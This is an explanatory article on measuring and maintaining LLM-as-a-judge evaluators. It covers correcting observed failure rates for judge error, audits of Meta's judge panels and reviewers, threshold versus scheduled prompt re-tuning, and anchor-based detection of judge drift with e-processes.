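If the agent gets worse and the true rate rises 10 points, from 20% to 30%, the observed rate rises only 5.5 points, from 26% to 31.5%. If the net detection rate were zero, the observed rate would stay the same however good or bad the agent became.

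The formula also works in reverse:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / net detection rate

An observed 26% gives (0.26 − 0.15) / 0.55, or 20%.

Agreement between raters can't do this job, because it may fall when they start to find more failures, even though their labels have improved.

A judge that misses more failures can still have higher accuracy. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the acceptable responses. The other caught 57% and passed 92%. The second judge was more accurate overall (90% against 85%), but its net detection rate was lower (0.49 against 0.61).

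Collot and colleagues conclude that the first judge is better for comparing models, but I think the two judges are closer than the example suggests. The second judge flags fewer responses, so its rate varies less from one sample to the next. By my calculation, the two judges would need almost the same number of responses to detect a small change from that starting rate. Net detection rate also gives both kinds of error equal weight, which would be wrong for a judge used to block dangerous advice.

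### Correcting a reported rate

Two researchers published the reverse formula for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which have to be estimated from a limited set of human labels. In the paper's simulations, 95% intervals around the judge's raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

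However, the correction needs many human labels. Suppose the panel above has a true failure rate of 20%, and people label 1,000 random conversations to measure its error rates. Even if the panel then judges an unlimited number of conversations, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 4.3 points either way. If people simply counted the failures in their 1,000 conversations, the margin would be about 2.5 points. A judge that is equally good at recognising both classes needs a net detection rate above about 0.71 before the correction gives a smaller margin than the human count. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although one of them was good enough on an easier benchmark.

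The correction can still save work if the same error rates apply for many weeks, because people don't have to label a new sample each time. But it becomes useless as the net detection rate approaches zero. An error of one point in the observed rate becomes 1.8 points in the corrected rate when the net detection rate is 0.55, and 50 points when it is 0.02.

Correcting for a judge's errors can also make matters worse when its error rates differ between the outputs used to measure them and the outputs being judged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a net detection rate of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 12.7 points behind on the judge's raw verdicts, and 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49) after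 a correction that used the same error rates for both models. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. A company runs the same risk if it measures its judge only on the old version of a product and then uses it to compare that version with a new one.

Lee and colleagues' method also assumes that the human labels are correct. If people and the judge overlook the same failures, the corrected rate won't reflect them. This assumption didn't fully hold for Meta, whose experts changed some of their reference labels after reviewing disagreements.

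### What the audits found

Meta's auditors compared the panel's verdicts on live conversations with human labels that had gone through independent review. The table gives net detection rates.

| Audit | Agent failures | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Final | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human reviewers assisted by the judge, final audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

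In the first audit, the panel flagged real agent failures slightly less often than other conversations. If it had been this bad all year, its reported rate of agent failures would have provided almost no information about the agents. Luo and Gao say that people working with the panel had been making up for its weakness.

They also say that every component had looked acceptable on its own. The rule for combining verdicts may be part of the reason, because a single false alarm is enough to blame the agent. Suppose six judges each look for a different kind of fault, and each independently catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of conversations without that fault. Each judge has a net detection rate of 0.50. Together, they flag 76% of conversations with one fault and 47% of those with none, so the panel's net detection rate is about 0.30.

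This can't explain the whole result, because the combined rate stays above zero as long as every judge is better than chance and their errors are independent. The judges may also have done worse on live conversations than on their test sets, or blamed agents for information that businesses hadn't supplied. Luo and Gao don't report a diagnosis.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a similar gap at another company, in an agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. In one batch, the agent's built-in judge caught two of the nine recurring problems that people identified. In another, it flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge's rubric covered intent, brand voice and personalisation, but many ordering errors fall outside those categories.

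Luo and Gao give neither sample sizes nor confidence intervals for their audits. If each audit covered 300 conversations, 60 of them with agent failures, the margin of error on the agent-failure score would be roughly ±0.14. The overall rise from −0.022 to 0.550 would be far too large to be chance, but the step from 0.22 to 0.33 could be chance. The panel's final deficit on agent failures could be too, as could its lead on missing information if missing-information failures were about as common as agent failures.

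Luo and Gao's other measurements don't show that lead, though there is a plausible reason for it, since software can search a catalogue for a missing fact more thoroughly than a tired reviewer can. They tracked one agent in one locale for four and a half months, using a rolling two-week sample. Human reviewers stayed ahead of the panel on all four measures, and were still 0.29 ahead on missing information at the end. Over this period, the panel gained 0.55 on agent failures and 0.17 on missing information, while the reviewers gained between 0.11 and 0.16 on each measure.

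Meta revised its guidelines, released new judges and trained its reviewers during those months, and the audit samples changed too. There was no comparison group without these changes, so the data can't show which of them helped. The data also come from a single company.

### Investigating people as well as judges

At Netflix, a low score leads to re-tuning the judge, while at Meta it can start an investigation of the reviewers, the guidelines and the judges, without assuming which is at fault. This makes sense because the reference labels come from people. If reviewers have been missing failures, re-tuning the judges to match their labels would train the judges to miss the same ones. Luo and Gao don't say how low the score has to fall before an investigation starts.

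Much of the evidence for an investigation comes from routine disagreements. A judge and a reviewer label each sampled conversation separately, and the reviewer doesn't see the judge's verdict. If they agree, their label stands. If not, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Meta's best annotators check a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.

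Each disagreement may lead Meta to correct a reviewer, clarify a guideline or improve a judge. The judges' prompts implement the guidelines, so a new guideline also requires a new version of the judges. When the judge and the first reviewer make the same mistake, however, they agree, so Meta does not send the conversation to the stronger reviewer, and only an independent audit would find the mistake.

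Meta also tests the reviewers every two weeks on conversations with settled labels, and slips similar conversations into their normal work without telling them. The fortnightly tests led Meta to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. Before releasing each new version of the judges, Meta checks it against a separate, fixed set of expert labels.

Luo and Gao give two examples of recovery after an investigation. On one product, recall for failed conversations (the share of failures found) rose from 0.58 to 0.80. On another, recall for missing information rose from 0.24 to 0.81. They describe these as improvements to the human labelling process, but don't say what went wrong in either case or what fixed it.

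Recall alone can't show that the labels got better overall, because flagging more conversations raises recall even if many of the extra flags are wrong. Some improvement is also likely after an unusually bad reading, because the next one tends to be closer to normal. That effect alone probably can't explain a rise from 0.24 to 0.81 unless the samples were tiny.

### Combining the verdicts

Luo and Gao also compared the combined process with a judge alone and a reviewer alone. Each had to decide whether the agent had done what the customer asked. Precision is the share of conversations labelled complete that were actually complete, and recall is the share of complete conversations that were labelled complete. I calculated the last column from the other three.

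| Agent | Labelled by | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Net detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Judge | 75.6 | 66.7 | 53.8 | 0.40 |
| A | Reviewer | 67.9 | 51.3 | 73.1 | 0.38 |
| A | Combined | 82.1 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 0.62 |
| B | Judge | 75.0 | 55.8 | 68.6 | 0.46 |
| B | Reviewer | 75.0 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 0.36 |
| B | Combined | 81.7 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 0.57 |

The combined process did best on every measure for both agents, but the samples were probably small. All of Agent A's percentages fit a sample of 78 conversations, 26 of them completed. If that was the sample, the combined process got 64 right and the judge 59, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who labelled every conversation incomplete would have got 52 right, one fewer than the reviewer. For Agent B, the judge's and combined figures fit a sample of 120, which would mean the combined process got eight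 more conversations right than the judge.

According to Luo and Gao, combining the judge and the reviewer mainly improved recall compared with the judge alone, and precision compared with the reviewer alone. That is true for Agent A. For Agent B, combining them mainly improved precision compared with the judge and recall compared with the reviewer, so a company can't rely on either one having the same strength for every agent.

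The combined process also had a stronger reviewer to settle disagreements, which the other two processes lacked. Some or all of the gain could have come from that reviewer. A fairer comparison would have a stronger reviewer settle disagreements between two ordinary reviewers, then test whether replacing one of the two with a judge made any difference.

Experiments elsewhere have had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI system and human raters both checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the human raters' majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. Using the human verdict only when the AI's confidence was low raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the true gain may be a little smaller.

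*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The AI was right on 65.3% of them, and people were right on another 12.7% that it got wrong, so a perfect way of choosing between them would score 78.0%. The methods tested averaged 0.3 points worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Confidence scores were poor at showing whose answer to trust. Meta sends disagreements to a person who rereads the conversation, which costs more but may work better.

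Shi and colleagues also found a good reason to hide the judge's verdict from the first reviewer. On items the AI got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they saw a list of answers the AI suggested. Jain and colleagues likewise found that people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and explanation. Meta's stronger reviewer knows that the first two labels conflict, which should encourage careful review, but also reads the judge's argument for its label.

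### When the disagreements disappeared

The audits of the single agent continued for ten weeks after the four and a half months of gains. All but one of the scores levelled off, moving by no more than 0.05. The panel's score on missing information fell by 0.07, losing about two-fifths of its earlier gain.

Then the reviewers' labels stopped differing from the auditors' labels on any measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' performance from that point on as unmeasurable rather than perfect, and report no further scores for them. They don't explain the change, but the same pattern would appear if the auditors had begun accepting the reviewers' labels without checking them. In that case, the panel's later scores would also be in doubt, because they would measure how well the panel matched the reviewers, including their mistakes.

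## Re-tuning by threshold or by timetable: an experiment on chatbot judges

Netflix re-tunes a judge when its score falls below a threshold, while Walmart recalibrates its judges every quarter. Neither company's paper compares the two approaches. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tried both on the same judge and conversations. The best threshold rule beat the timetable, but it could also re-tune the judge about four times as often.

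### A sudden change in the conversations

The conversations come from FairBotBench, a set of 600 German and English exchanges between online shoppers and chatbots. As Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, three annotators rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation.

In each run, a judge scored 500 turns in sequence, each made up of a customer's message and the chatbot's reply. After each turn, the system received the average of three human ratings. The researchers measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's score and the human average. If the judge gives a turn a 4 and people average 3.3, the error for that turn is 0.7.

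They tested two judges, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano and Google's open-weight Gemma 4. A language model wrote the starting prompt from a one-sentence description of bias. The prompt was poor because it tells the judge to score each reply "relative to the others", although the judge sees only one. A company that starts with a careful prompt might gain less from re-tuning. In Janusko and colleagues' tests, replacing a short rubric with the annotators' full guidelines raised agreement on toxicity for all four open models, in one case from −0.40 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement.

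After turn 214, the researchers switched abruptly to turns with a different spread of human scores. The judge's model and the human standard stayed the same, so this was purely a distribution shift. The researchers used three kinds of stream and sampled each three times.

### What re-tuning changed

The researchers tried several ways of re-tuning the prompt, both alone and in sequence.

| Method | What it changes | How it finds the change |
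|---|---|---|
| Rubric Synthesis | The scoring rubric | A larger model, GPT-5.4, writes 12 new rubrics, and the best one replaces the current rubric if it does better |
| GEPA | The instructions | A language model studies how the judge handled recent turns and proposes revisions |
| SIMBA | Rules and graded examples | It adds a rule or changes the examples, then keeps the versions that score well |
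| Example selection | Graded examples | It searches for the most useful set to show the judge |

Using more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) did not always lower the error. For Gemma, a medium version of SIMBA used about 18.7 million tokens, and a large version used 26.3 million with no improvement.

Each re-tuning drew on the turns since the previous one, and chose between candidate prompts by testing them on the turns that the previous re-tuning had drawn on. The medium version of Rubric Synthesis compared 13 prompts on only 16 turns, and the small version compared them on only five, so the best-scoring prompt may often have won by luck.

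### Lost ground after the shift

Before the shift, most re-tuned prompts had much smaller errors than the untouched starting prompt. The table shows the percentage reduction in error on the "Low-First" streams, in which turns with low human scores came first. A negative figure means the re-tuned prompt did worse than the untouched one.

| Judge and method | Before shift | Just after shift | After next re-tuning | End |
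|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Rubric Synthesis (medium) | 58.0 | −12.1 | 10.8 | 24.9 |
| GPT, GEPA then example selection | 50.6 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemma, SIMBA (medium) | 58.7 | 31.3 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| Gemma, example selection (large) | 39.7 | 39.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |

Across all three kinds of stream, the typical lead over the untouched prompt shrank for all 12 configurations just after the shift, and some runs did worse than that prompt. By the end, all 12 were ahead again, but ten had not regained their earlier lead. On the "Easy" streams alone, however, eight of the 12 improved relative to the untouched prompt after the shift.

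On the Low-First streams, some of the lead disappeared because the untouched prompt happened to suit the new turns better. With GPT-5.4-nano, the untouched prompt's error fell from roughly 0.85 to 0.6. But the medium Rubric Synthesis prompt also got worse, with its error rising from 0.37 to 0.66.

Over-specialisation probably explains that rise. Suppose people score most of the early replies around 2. A rubric that pushes the judge towards 2 will produce small errors, even if the judge can't distinguish a biased reply from a fair one. The errors will become large once people score most replies around 4. Kleinkop and colleagues also suspect specialisation, although they say their experiments can't establish the cause.

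The next scheduled re-tuning sometimes made matters worse. On the "Split" streams, the medium Rubric Synthesis prompt for GPT-5.4-nano had an error 78% larger than the untouched prompt's just after the shift, and 106% larger after the re-tuning at turn 265. This is possibly because that re-tuning picked its winner on turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift, so it could favour a prompt suited to the earlier kind of conversation. About half the test turns for the following re-tuning came from after the shift, and the new prompt's error was 36% smaller than the untouched prompt's.

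### Six scheduled re-tunings against a threshold

The timetable put the first re-tuning at turn 20 and the second 30 turns later, then made each gap 1.5 times as long as the last. If n is the number of re-tunings so far,

next re-tuning = last re-tuning + 20 × 1.5ⁿ

Rounded up, this gives turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. Most re-tunings happen early, when the prompt is at its worst, but the delay after a shift depends on where the shift happens to fall in the schedule. The shift after turn 214 came 51 turns before the next re-tuning. A shift just after turn 265 would have come 152 turns before the next one, and a shift after turn 417 would not have been followed by any re-tuning before the stream ended.

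The threshold rule has two settings, the window length w and the threshold τ (tau):

1. Record the judge's error on each new turn.
2. Once the window contains w turns, average the latest w errors.
3. If the average is τ or higher, re-tune the prompt.
4. Empty the window, and wait for w new turns before checking again.

The last step is a cool-down, which prevents the same run of bad verdicts from triggering several re-tunings. The researchers tried two window lengths and two thresholds on the Low-First streams, with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge. The table shows the median error over the whole stream.

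| Trigger | GEPA | Rubric Synthesis (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 turns, τ = 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Last 20 turns, τ = 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Last 50 turns, τ = 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Last 50 turns, τ = 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Timetable | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The short window with the lower threshold did best for both methods. The timetable's result for GEPA is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives 0.55 for what appears to be the same set-up. If 0.55 is correct, the 50-turn rules have almost no advantage over the timetable, but the 20-turn rules are still clearly ahead. The choice of method mattered about as much as the trigger, since two combinations of methods reached 0.50 on the same streams with the timetable.

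The winning rule could re-tune up to 25 times in 500 turns, compared with six for the timetable. Its average error stayed above 0.4, so it probably used many of those chances. A timetable that re-tuned every 20 turns might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't test one. Their result is therefore better evidence for frequent re-tuning than for thresholds. It also rests on one benchmark and three runs per setting.

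Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, compared ways of deciding when to update a model that predicts late flights: never, at fixed intervals, after a measure of drift had exceeded a threshold three times in a row, or by a learned rule. The learned rule updated the model in only 1.6% of periods and beat a timetable matched to make about as many updates.

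The flight model was barely better than chance under any of the rules. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.21 with the learned rule, 0.17 with updates every ten periods and 0.15 with the threshold. Predicting that every flight would be late would have scored about 0.30. The threshold also had to be set again for a second dataset, so τ = 0.4 may not suit other data.

### Choosing the window and the threshold

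A short window reacts quickly but is noisy. Suppose the errors on individual turns are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.4. The table shows the chance that the average over one full window reaches the threshold.

| Judge's true average error | 20 turns, τ = 0.4 | 50 turns, τ = 0.4 | 20 turns, τ = 0.6 | 50 turns, τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (healthy) | 29% | 19% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |
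| 0.65 (after a shift) | 99.7% | Over 99.9% | 71% | 81% |

The best-performing setting in Kleinkop and colleagues' experiment would often re-tune a healthy judge. This would happen more often than the table suggests, because the rule checks again after every new turn. Raising τ to 0.6 nearly eliminates these false alarms but makes the rule slower to respond to a real problem. A longer window reduces noise, but it also lengthens the wait for the first verdict after a shift and the cool-down after each re-tuning.

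False alarms do the most damage when the number of retrainings is limited. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports 3,933 simulated runs with simple prediction models, with most runs limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. When the models stayed fixed between retrainings, a timetable beat both an error threshold and a statistical drift detector after sudden and gradual shifts. On artificial data, its accuracy was about 9 to 16 percentage points higher. The threshold and the detector did better than the timetable only when conditions kept switching back and forth.

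Before the shift arrived, the error-threshold method had used most of its allowed re-tunings on false alarms caused by noise. Dasari set the threshold at 27%. The normal error rate was 23.8% and varied by only 1.2 points between configurations, but the average over a window of 200 predictions varies by about 3 points, so roughly one window in seven would reach 27% by chance. Kleinkop and colleagues set no limit on re-tunings, so a false alarm used tokens but didn't prevent a later re-tuning. That difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies.

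The judge may also be unable to reach a fixed τ when people disagree about the replies, and the rule will then re-tune after every cool-down. Kong and colleagues' moving threshold at Netflix is meant to avoid this.

*Learning with Drift Detection*, an early paper on the subject by Gama, Medas and colleagues, instead compares a model with its own best record. If the model's lowest error rate was 10% over 900 labels, with a standard error of 1 point, the method issues a warning when the current error rate plus its standard error reaches 12%, and declares drift at 13%. If the error falls again before reaching the drift level, the method treats the warning as a false alarm. Once it declares drift, it trains a new model only on examples that arrived after the warning. The re-tuning at turn 265 chose its prompt on outdated turns, which would be less likely under this rule.

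### When a re-tuning pays for itself

None of these thresholds considers what a re-tuning costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, choose the schedule that minimises

total cost = (cost of one retraining × number of retrainings) + (cost of one error × number of errors)

Suppose a re-tuning costs $600, including labels and human review, a wrong verdict costs 10 cents, and the judge gives 100,000 verdicts a week. Improving the judge's accuracy by two percentage points prevents 2,000 wrong verdicts a week, which saves $200. The re-tuning pays for itself after three weeks, but it loses money if the conversations change again after only two weeks.

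Drift detectors can't make this calculation. Using data on Australian electricity prices, Regol and colleagues worked out the best schedule in hindsight, which was not to retrain at all when retraining was expensive and to retrain 5.6 times on average when it was cheap. ADWIN, a standard detector that checks for differences between older and newer data, retrained about once in both cases. The researchers' own method, which forecasts how accurate the old and retrained models would be, retrained 0.1 times in the expensive case and 2.5 times in the cheap one. Its total cost was lower than ADWIN's in both.

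In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) use past data to find the retraining rule that would have cost least. They test retraining when the current loss crosses a threshold, when the loss accumulated since the last retraining crosses a threshold, and at fixed intervals. The threshold on current loss came closest to the best possible cost on seven of nine datasets. The fixed interval came closest on the other two, where changes may have followed a regular pattern. For an AI judge, a threshold on accumulated loss could catch a lasting decline too small to cross a weekly threshold.

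Their results also show that frequent retraining can add little accuracy. On the electricity data, ADWIN retrained 20 times and reached 72% accuracy, while the best schedule averaged 2.4 retrainings and reached 71%.

Evidence from other systems is mixed. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) reports that retraining computer-capacity forecasts after detected drift, rather than monthly, halved the number of retrainings and gave lower errors on half of the series. In a comparison planned in advance for *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a drift-triggered system never retrained when nothing had changed, while a system on a timetable retrained three times. But when drift harmed the model, the triggered system reacted too late and too little, and overall it did not beat the timetable. Moving only the model's decision threshold worked best when drift was harmful, so full retraining isn't always the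 right response to an alert.

### The labels a trigger needs

Kleinkop and colleagues gave their threshold rule a clean human score immediately after every turn, but they acknowledge that real feedback is often late, sparse, noisy or disputed. If labels arrive a week late, the rule can't react until at least a week after the shift.

Sparse labels also slow down re-tuning by threshold. If a company has people rate one turn in a thousand, a window of 20 rated turns spans 20,000 turns. A timetable needs fewer labels, because people only have to rate enough turns for each re-tuning. The medium version of Rubric Synthesis used up to 21 turns to write new rubrics and 16 to test them, so six re-tunings would need about 220 rated turns instead of 500.

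The right threshold also depends on the number of raters. With one rater per turn instead of three, the random error in the human scores is about 1.7 times as large. This raises the judge's measured error even though its verdicts haven't changed, so a τ chosen for averaged ratings could trigger unnecessary re-tunings.

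## Telling a changed judge from a changed product

Kleinkop and colleagues could track their judge's error because a human score followed every turn. A company with a live product rarely has human scores for every turn, so it watches the judge's average score. If the average falls, either the product has got worse or the judge, often a model on another company's servers, has changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls this "evaluator-replacement ambiguity".

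Suppose the average score an AI judge gives a chatbot falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If the judge has become stricter but the team blames the chatbot, engineers look for a fault that doesn't exist and may withdraw a good release. If the chatbot has got worse but the team blames the judge, they may add 0.10 to every score to restore the old average. The dashboard then looks normal while users still get the worse answers. A judge can also become more lenient as the product declines, so the average may not move.

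### How much an update can move the scores

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints (addresses through which customers use a hosted model) every hour for more than four months. They sent each one the letter "x" and looked for changes in the probabilities of the next token. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks, or 2.2 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.8 at Chutes, another host. The test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, return the probabilities it needs. The test also can't show whether a change affects a judge's scores.

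Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A new version of a judge can score the same work very differently. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five changes of version shifted the average score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays an average of 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next would see its writing scores fall steeply even if its students wrote just as well.

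Other updates matter less. Yang and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between neighbouring releases of MiniMax's models. A company can also change its judge by editing the prompt. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) kept the answers and the judge's version fixed and found that one rewritten set of instructions lowered the overall score by 4.09 points.

The obvious precaution is to keep using one version of the judge, but this works only until the supplier withdraws that version. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

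### Re-scoring old outputs

In June 2026, Yitao Li proposed a method for telling the two causes apart. Like Microsoft's check on Bing's labeller, it makes the judge score the same items repeatedly. The company keeps a set of old outputs, called anchors, with human labels that never change. The current judge re-scores a random anchor after, for example, every fifth new output from the product. Changes to the product can't affect these scores because the anchors are already written. If the scores shift, the judge's model, prompt or settings must have changed.

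Li measures the gap between the judge's score and the human label on each anchor, then compares the average gap with its value when monitoring began. Because the labels are fixed, the average gap changes by exactly as much as the judge's average score, so the company could detect a change without human labels. The labels are more useful after a change is detected, because they show whether the new judge scores closer to the human labels than the old one.

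A separate monitor watches the product. A small, cheap judge scores every output, and a stronger judge, which Li treats as the truth, also scores a random sample. Prediction-powered monitoring uses the sample to correct the cheap scores. In its simplest form, the corrected score for an output in the sample is

corrected score = cheap score + (strong score − cheap score) / sampling rate

Outputs outside the sample keep the cheap judge's score. Suppose the cheap judge gives an output 0.8, the strong judge would give it 0.5, and the sampling rate is 30%. If the output falls in the sample, its corrected score is 0.8 − (0.8 − 0.5)/0.3, or −0.2. The average over many such outputs is 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.5, which is the strong judge's score. Li's monitor builds on *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025), which combines this kind of correction with a test that stays valid whenever the analyst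 stops.

The correction relies on the strong judge staying the same. If that judge becomes stricter, the corrected scores fall and the monitor reports a worse product.

### Two alarms and a wait

A stricter judge can therefore set off both monitors, and the product alarm may come first. Li's rule allows the anchors some time to catch up, measured in new outputs:

1. If the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm, or within the waiting window after it, blame the judge.
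2. If the product alarm sounds and the anchors stay quiet throughout the window, blame the product.
3. If neither alarm sounds, report nothing.

The table shows an invented example with a window of 300 outputs.

| Output | Event |
|---|---|
| 300 | The supplier makes the judge stricter |
| 600 | The product alarm sounds, and the wait begins |
| 750 | The anchor alarm sounds, so the verdict is "judge" |
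| 900 | The wait would have ended here, with the verdict "product" if the anchors had stayed quiet |

With a window of 50 outputs, the team would have blamed the product at output 650. A longer window prevents some of these mistakes but delays the verdict on every real fault in the product.

If the judge and the product both change, the correct verdict under this rule is still "judge". The team can no longer trust the judge that raised the product alarm, so they have to recalibrate the judge before they can tell whether the product changed.

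### Why constant checking causes false alarms

Even monthly checks can produce a false alarm within a year. A monitor that tests the latest window of scores after every new item soon runs hundreds of tests. Because the windows overlap, the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly than it would with independent tests, but it keeps growing as long as the monitor runs.

A stricter cut-off solves this only if the number of tests is fixed in advance. *CELEUS* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating language models, explains that the guarantees of "anytime-valid" methods hold no matter when the analyst stops.

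Li uses an anytime-valid method called an e-process, which measures evidence as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the judge has become stricter. The gap on each anchor is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each new gap multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ × (baseline gap − new gap)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must set before it gets the new score. If the judge hasn't changed, the new gaps equal the baseline on average, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bet is fair. If the judge has become stricter, the gaps tend to be lower and the wealth tends to grow.

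Suppose the baseline is 0.50 and λ is 1.

| Anchor | New gap | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.44 |

The third score went against the bet, so the wealth fell. If every later gap were 0.40, the wealth would pass 10 after another 21 anchors.

The monitor sounds the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most α. For a 10% chance, the threshold is 10. This follows from Ville's inequality. If many gamblers each start with 1 unit, make only fair bets and stop on reaching 10, their average wealth can't exceed 1. At most 10% of them can reach 10, because if more did, those gamblers alone would bring the average above 1. This holds however long they play. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same threshold in E-valuator, a system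 that checks a model's answer step by step for signs that it will be wrong.

One of Li's datasets has five scoring criteria, and the judge could become stricter or more lenient on each. The monitor therefore runs ten bets at once, and each has to reach 100 rather than 10 to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 10%.

### What happened in the experiments

Li tested the method on human-rated chatbot replies from HelpSteer2, a public dataset, and human-rated summaries of Reddit posts. The strong judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each run replayed stored scores for a stream of 1,200 outputs, and any change came at output 300. The main version of the method used 200 anchors and re-scored one after every five outputs.

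The table compares three tests for a changed judge, each with 60 runs per condition on the chatbot replies.

| Test | False alarms with no change | Detected a more lenient model | Detected a stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| E-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |

The rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry standard, compares a window of recent scores with the baseline after every new score. It raised an alarm in all 60 runs, but in 16 of them it did so before anything had changed. Page–Hinkley is an older test that adds up departures from the average. Li set its threshold using streams with no change, which controlled false alarms, but the test then almost never detected the more lenient model.

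That model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Li substituted for Gemini 3.1 Pro without giving the monitor any record of the switch. Li calls this a silent version change, although Li switched to a different model and Google did not make an unannounced update. The full method attributed the change to the judge in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot replies and 50 of 60 on summaries, and reported nothing in the other ten summary runs. The 97% in the table suggests that two of the 60 alarms on chatbot replies came before the switch and were correct only by chance.

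The method did not identify the product as the cause in any of these runs. But the product monitor checks only for falling scores, which a more lenient judge is unlikely to cause, so this result is weak evidence about the verdict rule.

The stricter prompt was a better test. It told the judge to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the product got worse too. The table shows how often the method wrongly found that only the product had changed.

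| Waiting window | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 outputs | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 outputs | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the longest window, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot replies and in every run on summaries. (Li reports the summary result as 240 of 240, but the detailed results cover only 120 runs.) The new prompt lowered scores more on summaries, so the anchors reacted sooner.

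Using too few anchors can be worse than having none, because a team with no anchors would at least know that it couldn't tell whether the judge or the product had changed. With 50 anchors, one re-scored every 20 outputs, and a simulated harsher judge, the method attributed the change in scores to the product in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

The method also missed some real faults. When only the product got worse, it attributed the change to the product in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot replies and 56 of 60 on summaries. It wrongly attributed the change to the judge in two runs on each dataset and reported nothing in the rest. These cases were deliberately difficult, because the faults affected one type of output and the cheap judge scored the faulty outputs too high.

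Monitoring cost about 64% as much as using the strong judge on every output. The cheap judge accounted for 12.5 percentage points of that, the sample for about 30 and the anchors for about 20. A cheaper version cost 21% as much but missed most product faults. At Li's prices, a verdict from the strong judge costs about 0.16 cents, so the main version would save around $560 on a million outputs and less than a dollar on 1,200. These figures exclude the cost of human labels for the anchors.

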